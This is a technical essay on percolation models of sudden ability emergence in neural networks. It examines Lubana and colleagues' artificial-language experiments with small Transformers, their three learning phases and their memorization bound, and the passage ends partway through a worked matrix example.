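# Percolation models of how abilities emerge in neural networks

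## Sudden abilities and the idea of a connectivity threshold

Emergence here means a sudden improvement in an ability as training data, model size or computing power grows. Percolation models are attempts to explain why this sometimes happens after a long stretch of training in which a neural network showed almost no sign of the ability. They use the mathematics of random graphs, where many small clusters join into one large cluster once the number of links passes a critical value. The main test of the idea is in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, where Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on an artificial language. They tested whether one ability appeared later, and by the predicted amount, when the language had more properties to learn.

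### Reports of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected the cases that most of the later debate is about. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, and looked for curves that stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of compute and then rise. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. The score then rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at a larger scale, about $10^{23}$ operations and 68 billion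 parameters.

Some abilities appeared only in much larger models. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its full 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the change of architecture they had suggested. Size is not the only factor, however. On 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, a smaller PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, and Wei and colleagues name better training data as one likely reason. The threshold may therefore depend as much on the data as on the network.

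The jumps are puzzling because the training loss falls smoothly, following a regular curve over more than seven orders of magnitude of scale. The loss (here cross-entropy) is low when the model gives high probability to the word that comes next. Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on six of the tasks with jumps and found that it was already improving in models whose scores had not yet risen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that the jumps come from the scoring, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability that grows smoothly under a finer measure should count as emergent at all.

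Another response is that a smooth overall loss can hide abrupt changes in individual skills. The loss is an average over all the training text, so if sums make up one word in ten thousand, a model could learn arithmetic suddenly and the loss would barely change. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a hypothesis of this kind, in which a model learns many separate skills abruptly at different times, and these steps add up to what looks like a smooth curve. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that different models reach fixed accuracy levels on a set of tasks in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models), and that composite tasks mostly come after their component tasks.

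Averaging explains why the total is smooth, but not why a single ability should appear abruptly, or why it appears at one amount of data and not at half or double that amount. Wei and colleagues admitted that there were "few compelling explanations", and suggested building an artificial task out of several sub-tasks and observing how each improves.

### Phases, order parameters and crossovers

Wei and colleagues also called the jump a phase transition. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, credits them with making the idea concrete and rigorous. That seems generous, because they point only to a bend in a curve, and physicists usually require more evidence to call something a phase transition.

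A piece of iron shows what they want. Above about 770 °C the tiny magnets that its atoms form point in all directions and cancel out. Below that temperature they start to line up, and the iron becomes magnetic. Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity that one varies. Magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity whose change marks the transition. The ranges on either side, within which the iron's properties change only smoothly, are its phases. As the iron cools through the critical temperature, the magnetisation grows from zero, very steeply at first but without a jump, and physicists call this a continuous or second-order transition. (Water that boils does jump: its density drops at once from that of the liquid to that of steam.)

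If the same iron is placed in a strong external magnetic field, the field lines up some of its atoms at every temperature. The magnetisation still climbs as the iron cools, perhaps quickly, but there is no longer a temperature at which it starts from zero. This is a crossover, a change between two regimes that may be fast but has no critical point, even in an infinitely large system. A crossover and a true transition can look identical on a plot with only a handful of measurements. Measuring larger systems distinguishes them, because a true transition gets sharper as the system grows, while a crossover stays the same width.

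Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt. His essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes.

### A random graph that gains edges

Percolation is one of the simplest systems with a continuous transition. A small example starts with twelve dots, called nodes, and adds lines, called edges, one at a time between randomly chosen nodes. A connected component is a set of nodes that one can travel between along edges, so at the start there are twelve components of one node each.

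Suppose the first four edges form four separate groups of two, so that each edge connects one new pair of nodes. The fifth edge joins two of these groups into a group of four, the sixth does the same with the other two, and the seventh attaches a single node to one of the groups. There is now a group of five, a group of four and three single nodes, and 16 of the 66 possible pairs of nodes can reach each other. If the eighth edge lands between the two groups, it connects 5 × 4 = 20 new pairs, and the count rises from 16 to 36. An edge between two groups connects as many new pairs as the product of their sizes, so the eighth edge adds this many only because earlier edges had built larger groups. The ninth edge has about an even chance of falling inside the group of nine, where it connects no new pairs.

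Luck matters much less in a random graph with a million nodes than in one with twelve. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi described the behaviour of large random graphs in 1960, and *Asymptotic properties of random monomial ideals* (2026) gives the standard results in terms of the mean degree, the average number of edges that end at a node. While the mean degree is below 1, the largest component grows only as the logarithm of the number of nodes $n$. At exactly 1, it has roughly $n^{2/3}$ nodes, which in a graph of a million nodes is about 10,000, or 1%. Above 1, a single component holds a fixed share of the nodes however large the graph is. This is the giant component, and the density of edges at which it first appears is the percolation threshold.

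For a mean degree $c$, the giant component's share $S$ of the nodes solves

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS},$$

because a node stays outside the giant component only if none of its neighbours belongs to it. Up to $c = 1$ the only solution is zero. At $c = 1.1$ the share is about 18%, at 1.5 it is 58% and at 2 it is 80%. So the growth is steep, and yet it starts from zero without a jump, as the magnetisation of iron does. The share $S$ is the order parameter and the density of edges is the control parameter.

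Two qualifications matter for neural networks. First, the giant component still leaves out some nodes well above the threshold. Connecting every node takes a mean degree of about $\ln n$, which is nearly 14 for a million nodes. Second, only an infinite graph has a perfectly sharp threshold. In a graph of modest size, such as the thousand-node networks that *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) uses to illustrate the transition, the corner in the curve is slightly rounded.

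### A precedent from 1987

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, applied this mathematics to artificial intelligence long before large language models existed. Wei and colleagues cite their 1987 paper, "Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Systems", for the term. In its simplest model, as Luu explains in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), one process triggers $z$ others on average, each of these triggers $z$ more, and the expected total is $1/(1-z)$ when $z$ is below 1. The total is 2 for $z = 0.5$, 10 for $z = 0.9$ and 100 for $z = 0.99$, and it becomes infinite when $z$ reaches 1.

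*Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (Shrager, Hogg and Huberman, 1987) then tested the theory on models of memory in which activity flows from one item to the items linked with it. The researchers generated random networks of 100 nodes and raised the number of links from 20 to 100. The share of active nodes rose gradually, which they attributed to the networks' small size, but its relative fluctuations peaked near 50 links, at about the predicted transition point. They also noted that learning can consist of adding links between items already in memory, so performance might change abruptly where most people had assumed it would change smoothly. Their networks did not learn from data, so the study is a precedent for the argument but not evidence about trained models.

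### The percolation hypothesis

Lubana and colleagues draw the graph's links from the training data. The nodes are either entities, such as "man", "lawyer" and "telephone", or properties, such as "walk", "stoic" and "ring". Every edge joins an entity to a property, which makes the graph bipartite. When an entity and a property first occur together in training, they become a seen pair, and the graph gains an edge between them.

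Suppose the training text contains a walking man, a stoic man and a stoic lawyer, but no walking lawyer. A path still connects "lawyer" to "walk" through "stoic" and "man". "Telephone" and "ring" are in a separate component, so no path connects "lawyer" to "ring". The claim is that a network learns to treat pairs within one component as valid even if it has never seen them together. When there are few edges, most nodes are in small fragments, and the network can handle little beyond the pairs it has seen. Past the percolation threshold, most entities and properties of the same kind are in one component, and the ability to handle unseen pairs appears. Each training step adds new sentences, so the number of steps serves as the control parameter.

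Mathematics shows that the graph joins up at a certain density of edges, provided the edges arrive more or less at random. The claim that a Transformer uses the resulting paths is a conjecture, and no theorem about graphs can settle it. Lubana and colleagues write that they "posit" the correspondence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes a stronger claim in its summary, that a capability appears if and only if a graph of learned regularities percolates. It also uses a different graph, in which the nodes are regularities of grammar or concepts and the edges represent whether these can combine. This thesis is broader than the one about entities and properties, and the experiments on the artificial language do not test it in that form.

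In *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) described the hypothesis as a "qualitative theory" of how abilities may emerge as training data grow. The full paper, which appeared at the conference ICLR in 2025, goes further and offers a formal model with a testable prediction. The point of emergence, the training iteration at which an ability starts to improve quickly, should move later in proportion to the square root of the number of properties. The paper's conclusion, however, claims only a strong qualitative match between the model and the results.

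### A stricter definition of emergence

Lubana and colleagues think researchers have used "emergence" for too many different things, and they propose three conditions for calling a capability emergent. As data, compute or parameters grow, performance must improve discontinuously on a task that requires the capability, and several tasks must show such an improvement simultaneously. At that moment, the model must also be learning regularities of the process that generates the data, so that progress in the capability correlates directly with the learning of those regularities. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to work out what comes next. In natural language, context resolves ambiguity, and a model that learns this regularity gets better at many tasks at once, so the improvements have a common source.

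The third condition is the most important. It resembles how complexity science uses the term "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes emergent properties in that field as ones that a few higher-level variables can capture in place of a mass of detail. A steep curve alone does not show that an ability is emergent in this sense. The condition is also hard to check outside controlled experiments. The designers of an artificial language know its regularities because they wrote them, but nobody has a list of the regularities that GPT-3 had to learn before it could add three-digit numbers.

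In the preprint of the same paper, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) required "nonlinear" improvement, which they changed to "discontinuous" in the published version. "Nonlinear" was arguably too weak, since nearly every learning curve bends somewhere. But "discontinuous" is too strong if taken literally. They describe percolation as a second-order transition, in which the order parameter has no jump, so an ability that followed the giant component exactly would fail the first condition. It makes more sense to read "discontinuous" as "abrupt".

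The preprint also used the term "structure" for something the model acquires, such as certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text), and required this structure to be "instrumental" to learning the capability. The published version refers instead to "regularities" in the data and drops "instrumental", so the condition now requires only a correlation. The abstract still treats learning the regularities as a cause of the sudden growth, which two curves rising together can't establish.

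## The formal language and the training set-up

Testing the percolation hypothesis requires a record of the word pairs a network has seen and a complete list of the valid pairs. Lubana and colleagues created an artificial language that makes both available. Its grammar fixes the order of the parts of speech, and its type constraints determine which words may occur together.

### The grammar

The language uses a probabilistic context-free grammar. This is a list of rules that replace one symbol with a sequence of others, and each rule has a probability. "Context-free" means that a symbol's replacement does not depend on its neighbours. A program starts from the symbol for a whole sentence, picks a rule at random for each symbol that still has one, and stops when only parts of speech remain. These are the rules in the paper's appendix, with the abbreviations written out and the parts of speech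 in italics:

| Symbol | Possible replacements (probability) |
|---|---|
| Sentence | subject phrase + verb phrase (1.0) |
| Subject phrase | subject group (0.8); subject phrase + *conjunction* + subject phrase (0.2) |
| Verb phrase | *linking verb* + descriptor group (0.4); *verb* + *preposition* + object phrase (0.4); verb phrase + *conjunction* + verb phrase (0.2) |
| Object phrase | object group (0.7); object group + *conjunction* + object phrase (0.3) |
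| Subject group | *adjective* + *subject* (0.8); *subject* (0.2) |
| Object group | *adjective* + *object* (0.8); *object* (0.2) |
| Descriptor group | *adjective* + *descriptor* (0.8); *descriptor* (0.2) |

One of the paper's example sentences is "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496". Most words of the language are numbered labels like these, and an English counterpart might be "old lawyer is deeply stoic". To generate the sentence, the program starts with a subject phrase and a verb phrase. It replaces the subject phrase with a subject group (probability 0.8), and the subject group with an adjective and a subject (0.8). It replaces the verb phrase with a linking verb and a descriptor group (0.4), and the descriptor group with an adjective and a descriptor (0.8). About one sentence in five has this pattern, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 is about 0.20. Replacing the verb phrase with a verb,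 a preposition and an object phrase would instead have given a sentence like "old lawyer walks to small library".

The conjunction rules let phrases contain other phrases of the same kind, so sentences can become long. The researchers cap them at 75 words, but the average is about 10.

The printed rules don't fully specify the language. The vocabulary includes 20 adverbs, and one of the example sentences has an adverb before its verb, but no printed rule produces an adverb. The appendix also lists a symbol for the "immediate ancestor" of the verb that none of the rules uses. The list is probably missing a rule that turns this symbol into a verb with or without an adverb, but confirming this would require checking the published code.

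### The type constraints

The type constraints rule out sentences such as "lawyer is ringing", which the grammar alone would allow as readily as "lawyer is stoic". Lubana and colleagues represent these constraints as a bipartite graph of entities and properties. A concept class, such as humans, is a group of entities together with the properties valid for them.

The base setting has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided evenly among 10 classes that share no members. Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which makes 162,000 valid pairs per class and 1.62 million in the whole language. The researchers tie each entity to a random 15% of its class's properties, or about 270, and sentences that describe the entity use only those. About 243,000 pairs can therefore occur in training, and the other 1.38 million are valid but never occur, however long training lasts.

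Two entities of the same class share about 40 of their 270 properties (15%), while entities of different classes share none. This overlap is the only evidence in the descriptive sentences that two entities belong to the same class, because the language has no words for classes.

Descriptive constraints link an entity to a descriptor, the word after the linking verb. Relative constraints link a subject, a verb and an object. They are directional, because a verb limits both which entities can perform the action and which can undergo it. Verbs also express properties under the paper's definition, but the 200 verbs are counted separately in the vocabulary, so the 18,000 properties are best read as descriptors. The remaining words are 2 linking verbs, 20 adjectives, 20 adverbs, 3 prepositions and 2 conjunctions.

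After the grammar has produced a pattern, a second program fills in the words:

1. If the pattern has a verb, the program picks one at random, then picks objects that can undergo the action and subjects that can perform it.
2. If the pattern has a descriptor, the program picks any entities that are still missing. It then finds the entity that the descriptor belongs to and chooses at random among that entity's properties.
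3. It draws each adjective from one of two groups, which accompany entities and descriptors respectively.
4. It picks adverbs, linking verbs, prepositions and conjunctions freely.

In the formal language, an entity's class limits its descriptors and verbs, but an adjective in front of a noun comes from a small set that can apply to any entity. In the paper's English illustrations, "tall telephone" is invalid, which doesn't match this rule.

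### Three tasks

The network is trained on three tasks that use the same sentences. In free generation (80% of the training examples), the input is empty, and the network must produce any sentence that obeys the grammar and the type constraints. In unscrambling (10%), the input is a sentence with its words in random order, such as "has eAdj19 descriptor1496 pAdj7 subj5", and the network must restore "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496". In conditional generation (10%), the input is a few words, such as "subj5 descriptor1496", and the network must write a valid sentence that contains them.

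Lubana and colleagues chose unscrambling partly because large language models also improve suddenly at it. In their language, the task depends on both kinds of rule. The grammar places a subject before the linking verb, and knowledge of the classes helps the network match descriptors to subjects when a sentence has several of each.

### How the researchers score the network

Each score is an average over 1,000 randomly sampled strings. Grammaticality is the share of generated sentences that a parser accepts under the rules above. The descriptive type check is the share in which the entity and its descriptor belong to the same class. The relative type check is the share in which subject, verb and object fit together. With ten equal classes, a network that chose descriptors at random would pass the descriptive check 10% of the time.

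The descriptive check accepts any of the 1,800 properties of the class, not only the 270 that training links to the entity, so a network can get credit for an unseen pair. But a network that only repeated seen pairs would also pass, because the check applies to pairs that the network itself produces. A high score means that the network's choices are valid, but it doesn't measure how many of the unseen pairs the network would accept.

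For unscrambling, exact match is 1 if every word is in the right place and 0 otherwise, while per-token accuracy is the share of words in the right place. If the network returned "eAdj19 subj5 has descriptor1496 pAdj7", with the last two words swapped, exact match would be 0 and per-token accuracy 0.6. Partial credit matters because some critics argue that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps. Exact match also has a ceiling on some sentences, because when the subject and object each have an adjective, the scrambled words don't show which adjective goes where and the network can only guess.

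In the preprint, Lubana and colleagues also score unscrambling separately for descriptive and relative sentences, using length as a proxy for type. About 94% of sentences with at most 6 tokens are descriptive, and about 85% of those with 7 to 9 tokens are relative. For conditional generation, the score is the share of the given words that appear in the output.

To measure the probability of valid tokens, the researchers take a valid sentence such as "The fire was large", give the network everything except the last word, and record the probability it assigns to "large". The result therefore does not depend on what the network writes. If the test sentences draw evenly on the 1,800 valid descriptors of an entity, the average cannot exceed 1/1,800, or about 0.0006, because the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. A network that spread its probability over only the 270 descriptors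 it had seen would also reach this maximum. The score shows whether the network stays within the class, but by itself it cannot distinguish memory from inference.

A comparison of log-likelihoods comes closer to doing so. The preprint compares the log-likelihoods the network assigns to whole sentences made from pairs that can occur in training with those it assigns to sentences made from any valid pairs. The logarithm heavily penalises probabilities near zero, so a network that gave unseen pairs almost no probability would do much worse on the second set. Two further sets contain deliberate errors. One pairs entities with properties of the wrong class, and the other scrambles the word order. These sets show whether the network has simply begun to assign high probability to any sentence.

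### The network and its training

The network is a small GPT built from the public nanoGPT code. It has two Transformer blocks, each with two attention heads and a small feed-forward network with GELU activation. Each word of the language is one token, represented by 128 numbers, and the network learns its word and position representations during training. The two blocks have about 0.4 million parameters if they follow nanoGPT's usual proportions. The table of word representations is larger, with about 2.5 million parameters (around 19,000 words × 128 numbers).

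The researchers train the model to predict the next word, using Adam, a standard optimisation method, with a step size of 0.001 and batches of 128 sentences. Weight decay, a slight pull of the parameters towards zero, is 0.0001, and the norm of each gradient is limited to 1. Runs last up to 100,000 iterations, although power cuts and other computing problems ended some early. Most results are averages over three runs with different random seeds. A run takes about 12 hours, or about four days if the researchers also evaluate conditional generation, so most of the additional experiments omit that task.

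### Fresh data and the contrast with grokking

The program generates new sentences for every batch, a procedure called online learning. The network has trained on 1.28 million sentences after 10,000 iterations and 12.8 million after 100,000, with very few repeats. The learning rate stays constant, whereas many training runs lower it towards the end. A snapshot at 10,000 iterations is therefore the same as a complete run on a tenth of the data, and a plot against iterations is also a plot against the amount of data.

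Each batch brings new pairs and updates the parameters once, so the number of iterations measures both the amount of data seen and the amount of optimisation. If an ability appears at iteration 10,000, the network may have lacked the necessary pairs until then, or it may have had them earlier and needed more updates to learn from them. Training on repeated data could separate the two explanations. In a different setting, Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues argue in *The emergence of sparse attention* that more diverse data lengthen the time a Transformer needs to learn to attend to a few relevant words, and that repetition can shorten it.

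Training on fresh data also distinguishes this set-up from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported grokking in *Grokking* (2022), using a Transformer of almost the same size, with two layers, a width of 128 and about 0.4 million parameters outside the word table. They trained the network on half of all the equations for division modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Training accuracy was nearly perfect before 1,000 steps, but the network showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps, and test accuracy became nearly perfect only at about a million. By then the network had gone through the same few thousand equations about 100,000 times. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy tended to rise together.

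Lubana and colleagues argue that online learning has no separate training and test data, so explanations of grokking that begin with perfect memorisation of a training set are unlikely to apply. This argument is convincing for sentences but less so for pairs. They estimate that about a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so a full run has about 3.2 million descriptive sentences, or about 13 for each of the 243,000 pairs that can occur in training. The network can memorise these pairs, and the 85% of valid pairs that never occur in training effectively serve as a test set. Lubana and colleagues themselves describe a change from memorising to generalising in their results.

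Other work also makes the boundary less clear. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the gap between training and test error closed late and abruptly in a linear network that could not memorise its noisy training sample. It suggests that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten snapshots of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on most of its text only once. Its scores on groups of benchmark questions rose at different times, each well after its loss on the most closely related training text had levelled off. But they count a text as memorised when the model's loss on it is low and stable, which they note can happen before the model has trained on it. This is a looser meaning of memorisation than in the experiments with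 equations, where the network had trained on every example many times.

### What the artificial language leaves out

The artificial language lets the researchers vary the number of properties while keeping the grammar, verbs and entities the same, and count the seen pairs at any iteration, neither of which is possible with natural text. But the language is also simplified in ways that make it unusually favourable to a percolation model. The links within a class are random and evenly spread, as in the simplest random graphs, whereas in real text a few words are very common and most are rare. Classes in English also overlap. A lawyer and a telephone can both be old, for example, and one such shared property would connect their clusters.

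Unlike in English, every missing pair within a class in this language is valid, so a network that fills in all the gaps is always right. English lacks some pairs because they are false. Penguins share many properties with other birds, for example, but it would be wrong to infer that they fly. The experiments reward generalisation across a whole class and include no exceptions where it would fail.

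## What the models learned, and in what order

In the base setting, the network learned the grammar first, then which subjects and objects fit each verb. Much later, it partly learned which descriptors fit each entity. Lubana and colleagues had already reported separate phases of learning in their workshop paper, and they proposed percolation to explain them, so the existence of these phases cannot count as a test of the theory.

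### Three phases

After about 100 iterations, or 12,800 sentences, the network starts to write grammatical sentences. Grammaticality first peaks at about 1,000 iterations, and from then on about 90 to 95% of the sentences are correct. A network could get such a score by repeating one short pattern, so Lubana and colleagues also measured how deeply the grammar's rules are nested in each sentence. The depth in the language itself ranges from 2 to 15 and averages about 4.8, and the network's sentences stayed within this range.

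At about 1,000 iterations, the score on the relative type check rises from almost zero to nearly perfect. The score on the descriptive check also improves, but only to slightly above the chance level of 0.1. At this stage the network has learned to put a descriptor after "lawyer is", but it is about as likely to choose "ringing" as "stoic".

The score on the descriptive check stays near that level until about 10,000 iterations. It then grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of iterations, so each doubling of the data adds about the same amount. It reaches 30 to 35%, so about two thirds of the descriptive sentences still fail. The preprint's appendix describes the same growth as a straight line on a log-log plot, which would make it a power law. Between 15% at 10,000 iterations and about 33% at 100,000, a logarithmic curve and a power law differ by at most about two percentage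 points, so the data hardly favour one over the other. Under either description, the third phase starts with a change of slope rather than a jump.

Word frequency may explain much of this order. Under the printed rules, verbs and descriptors are equally common in the text, but the language has 200 verbs and 18,000 descriptors. After 1,000 iterations, the average verb has occurred more than 400 times and the average descriptor about five times. The network could hardly have learned much about individual descriptors by then, whether or not a connectivity threshold exists.

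### The other tasks and the losses

During the first phase the network is poor at unscrambling and conditional generation, although its per-token accuracy in unscrambling starts to rise as soon as grammaticality does. Shortly after the jump in the relative type check, both tasks improve suddenly on every measure. The gain in unscrambling comes mainly from relative sentences, and the score then levels off. Shortly after the third phase begins, both tasks start to improve again, and this time the gain in unscrambling comes from descriptive sentences.

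Lubana and colleagues conclude that the network first learns a general regularity and then uses it in narrower tasks. The delays fit this account, but they also mean that the improvements don't strictly meet the second condition of the definition, which requires them to be simultaneous. The order of events doesn't establish a cause, though, and the link is doubtful for descriptive sentences. The score for these uses sentences of at most six tokens, and most of the sentences have a single descriptor. For "has eAdj19 descriptor1496 pAdj7 subj5", the grammar alone determines the right order, so the network doesn't need to know the classes. But it must recognise and copy "descriptor1496", one of 18,000 rare words, and learning to do that may simply take as long as learning the classes.

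At about 1,000 iterations, the loss drops suddenly on all three tasks, most clearly in free generation. The losses for unscrambling and conditional generation drop again when those tasks improve. Because the loss gives partial credit, all-or-nothing scoring can't be the source of these jumps. The total loss is smoother, probably because averaging hides the separate steps. At the start of the third phase, however, the drop in the losses for unscrambling and conditional generation is small and visible only on an enlarged plot, as is the second rise in per-token accuracy. The reply to the objection that scoring creates the jumps is therefore much stronger for the second phase than for the third, which percolation is meant to explain.

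### Where the network looks

An attention map records how strongly each position in a sentence draws on earlier positions. Lubana and colleagues recorded these maps every 1,000 iterations and averaged them over 100 sentences with the same grammatical pattern. By 1,000 iterations the maps are sparse, with each position drawing on only a few others. (The main text says that attention already reflects the structure of the sentence within the first 100 iterations or so, but maps taken every 1,000 iterations are too far apart to show this.)

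In relative sentences, the pattern settles at about 5,000 iterations and then only sharpens. The object draws heavily on the verb, as expected if the network uses the verb to choose a fitting object. The verb draws on the adverb before it, and the adverb draws only on the subject, so information about the subject may reach the verb through the adverb.

Descriptive sentences take longer to learn. The positions of the linking verb and the descriptor attend little to the subject until about 30,000 iterations, when their attention to it increases substantially. Without information about the subject, a network can't choose descriptors better than chance, so the weak attention fits the long plateau in the descriptive check. The timing fits less well, because the check starts to improve at about 10,000 iterations, before that increase. Perhaps a little attention is enough for a small improvement,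 or the information reaches the descriptor by another route.

The late change in attention also makes it more plausible that the network had seen enough pairs early on and only needed more updates to learn to attend to the subject. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet and colleagues studied such delays in small Transformers trained on a variant of linear regression, and found that the time at which sparse attention emerges follows power laws. A power law in the timing would therefore not by itself distinguish percolation from other explanations.

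### How far memory alone could go

Lubana and colleagues argue that a network that had only memorised pairs could not reach 30 to 35% on the descriptive check. Their estimate of the best score such a network could have after $t$ iterations is, with one correction,

$$\text{Acc} = 0.1 + f \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{0.25\,B\,t\,|C|}{|E|\,|K|\,R\,f}\right).$$

The 0.1 is the score from guessing, and $f = 0.15$ is the share of valid pairs that can occur in training. $B = 128$ is the number of sentences per batch, and 0.25 is the estimated share of sentences that are descriptive. $|C| = 10$, $|E| = 900$ and $|K| = 18{,}000$ are the numbers of classes, entities and properties. $R$ is the number of times the network must see a pair to remember it, and is assumed to be at least four.

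By 10,000 iterations, the network has trained on 0.25 × 128 × 10,000 = 320,000 descriptive sentences. At four occurrences per pair, that is enough for 80,000 pairs, about a third of the 243,000 possible. The limit is therefore about 0.1 + 0.15/3 = 0.15, close to the network's score at that point.

The formula is corrected here to use "min", where both versions of the paper print "max". The "max" looks like a misprint, because it would make the last factor 1 instead of a third and give 0.25 at 10,000 iterations, not the reported 0.15. The main text also gives 20% as the best possible score, but the formula allows 25% once the network remembers every pair it can see, which takes about 30,000 iterations at four sightings per pair. The 20% may come from assuming two sightings instead of four, which gives almost exactly that figure at 10,000 iterations. Scores from late in training should be compared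 with 25%, which the network exceeds by 5 to 10 percentage points.

The estimate that a quarter of sentences are descriptive also seems low. Under the printed grammar, a verb phrase becomes a linking verb and a descriptor 40% of the time, and phrases joined by conjunctions add more, for an average of about 0.67 descriptors per sentence. The limit at 10,000 iterations depends on which figure one uses:

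| Sightings needed per pair | Limit with 0.25 descriptors per sentence | Limit with 0.67 descriptors per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 4 | 15% | 23% |

The formula is also generous because it assumes the sightings are spread as efficiently as possible. In random sampling, some pairs come up often and others not at all. With 320,000 sightings spread at random over 243,000 pairs, fewer than 5% would have come up four times. The close match at 15% is therefore weak evidence that the network was memorising pairs during the second phase. The final limit of 25% doesn't depend on these estimates.

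### Why the limit does not fit the score

More seriously, the formula describes a different test, in which an examiner draws valid pairs at random and asks the network whether each is acceptable. A network with a perfect memory would know 15% of them and have to guess the rest, so its score would indeed be limited to about 25%. But in the descriptive type check the network chooses the pairs itself, so it can pass by repeating those it has seen.

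A network that copied the training distribution perfectly would use only seen pairs and score 100%. To score 32.5%, it would need to use a remembered pair in only a quarter of its descriptive sentences and guess in the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325). Each pair occurs about 13 times in a full run, so the network would have ample opportunity to memorise the pairs. The type check therefore does not show that the observed performance is "infeasible" from memory alone.

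One score in the preprint is closer to the imagined examination. It takes a valid pair and checks whether the descriptor is among the 1,800 that the network ranks highest for that entity. A network that had memorized all 270 seen descriptors and ranked the others at random would pass about 22% of the time. Lubana and colleagues use this score to study when the change happens, but they do not compare it with what memorization alone could achieve.

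### Likelihoods of seen and unseen pairs

Comparing log-likelihoods gives better evidence of generalisation, because the comparison doesn't depend on which sentences the network generates. While the network learns the grammar, all grammatical sentences become more likely, whether or not their words fit together. Then valid sentences suddenly become more likely still, both those made from pairs that can occur in training and those made from any valid pairs. At the same point, sentences that break the type constraints become much less likely. Scrambled sentences are unlikely almost throughout, and later in training their likelihood suddenly falls much further.

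For the base setting, Lubana and colleagues describe the likelihood of sentences from the training distribution as only "very slightly better" than that of sentences with any valid pairs. Such a small gap late in training is hard to reconcile with pure memorization, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the network puts a quarter of its probability on the descriptors it has learned for an entity and spreads the rest evenly over all 18,000, which would give about the observed score on the type check. If it has learned only the 270 seen descriptors, each is about 23 times as probable as an unseen one from the same class. That should produce a noticeable difference, about 3 in natural log probability for every unseen pair. If it has learned all 1,800 descriptors of the class, seen and unseen ones are equally probable.

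Before the third phase, though, the network largely ignores the entity when it chooses a descriptor, so it can't tell any of the pairs apart and gives seen and unseen ones the same likelihood. The sentences with invalid pairs don't remove this ambiguity, because the description of the test doesn't limit the errors to descriptors. Some sentences may break the type constraints with a verb that doesn't fit its subject or object. A sudden fall in the likelihood of the invalid sentences resembles the jump in the relative check at about 1,000 iterations more than the slow growth of the descriptive check after 10,000.

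The case for generalisation depends on two observations from late in training: the network scores well above chance on the descriptive check, and the gap between seen and unseen pairs is still small. Together they make it likely that the network has learned something about whole classes, though a test with only wrong-class descriptors as errors would be more conclusive. Neither shows how the network came to accept the unseen pairs, and following paths in a graph is only one possible explanation.

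### More entities, more properties and fewer classes

Lubana and colleagues found the same order of learning in the other languages they tried. They varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800 in steps of 1,600, and repeated the experiments with 1,800 entities instead of 900 and with 2 classes instead of 10. In each setting, the number of properties barely affected when the network learned the grammar. The relative check rose as soon as grammaticality reached its maximum, while the descriptive check stayed on a plateau before it started to grow. Results varied little across random seeds. A further experiment with 27,600 properties and conditional generation gave the same order.

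With 1,800 entities, the number of valid pairs doubles to 3.24 million, and the curves keep the same shape. Lubana and colleagues call the results with two classes "less prominent", and the late rise in the descriptive check is clear only in a closer view. This is probably partly because random choice passes the check half the time, so the score can rise by at most 50 points instead of 90. The classes are also larger, so about 1.2 million pairs can occur in training, five times as many as in the base setting, and each appears a fifth as often.

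The main text overstates the range of settings by calling it an "extremely broad array." The experiments vary the numbers of entities, properties and classes, but they all use the same grammar and small network, and the order of learning might depend on either. Testing a grammar that produces descriptors much more often than verbs would show how far word frequency explains the late start of the third phase.

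## How shared properties could support unseen pairs

The percolation account needs a rule that uses the pairs in the training text to predict which pairs a network accepts. Lubana and colleagues state this rule with two matrices, one for the data and one for the inferences. The rule works well on an example without errors but fails if the data contain even one.

### Two matrices and a worked example

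The concept density matrix $D$ has a row for every entity and a column for every property. Each entry is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much data there is for that pair. In the example that Lubana and colleagues print in the preprint, the rows are Man, Lawyer and Telephone, the columns are Walk, Stoic and Ring, and every entry is 0 or 1:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

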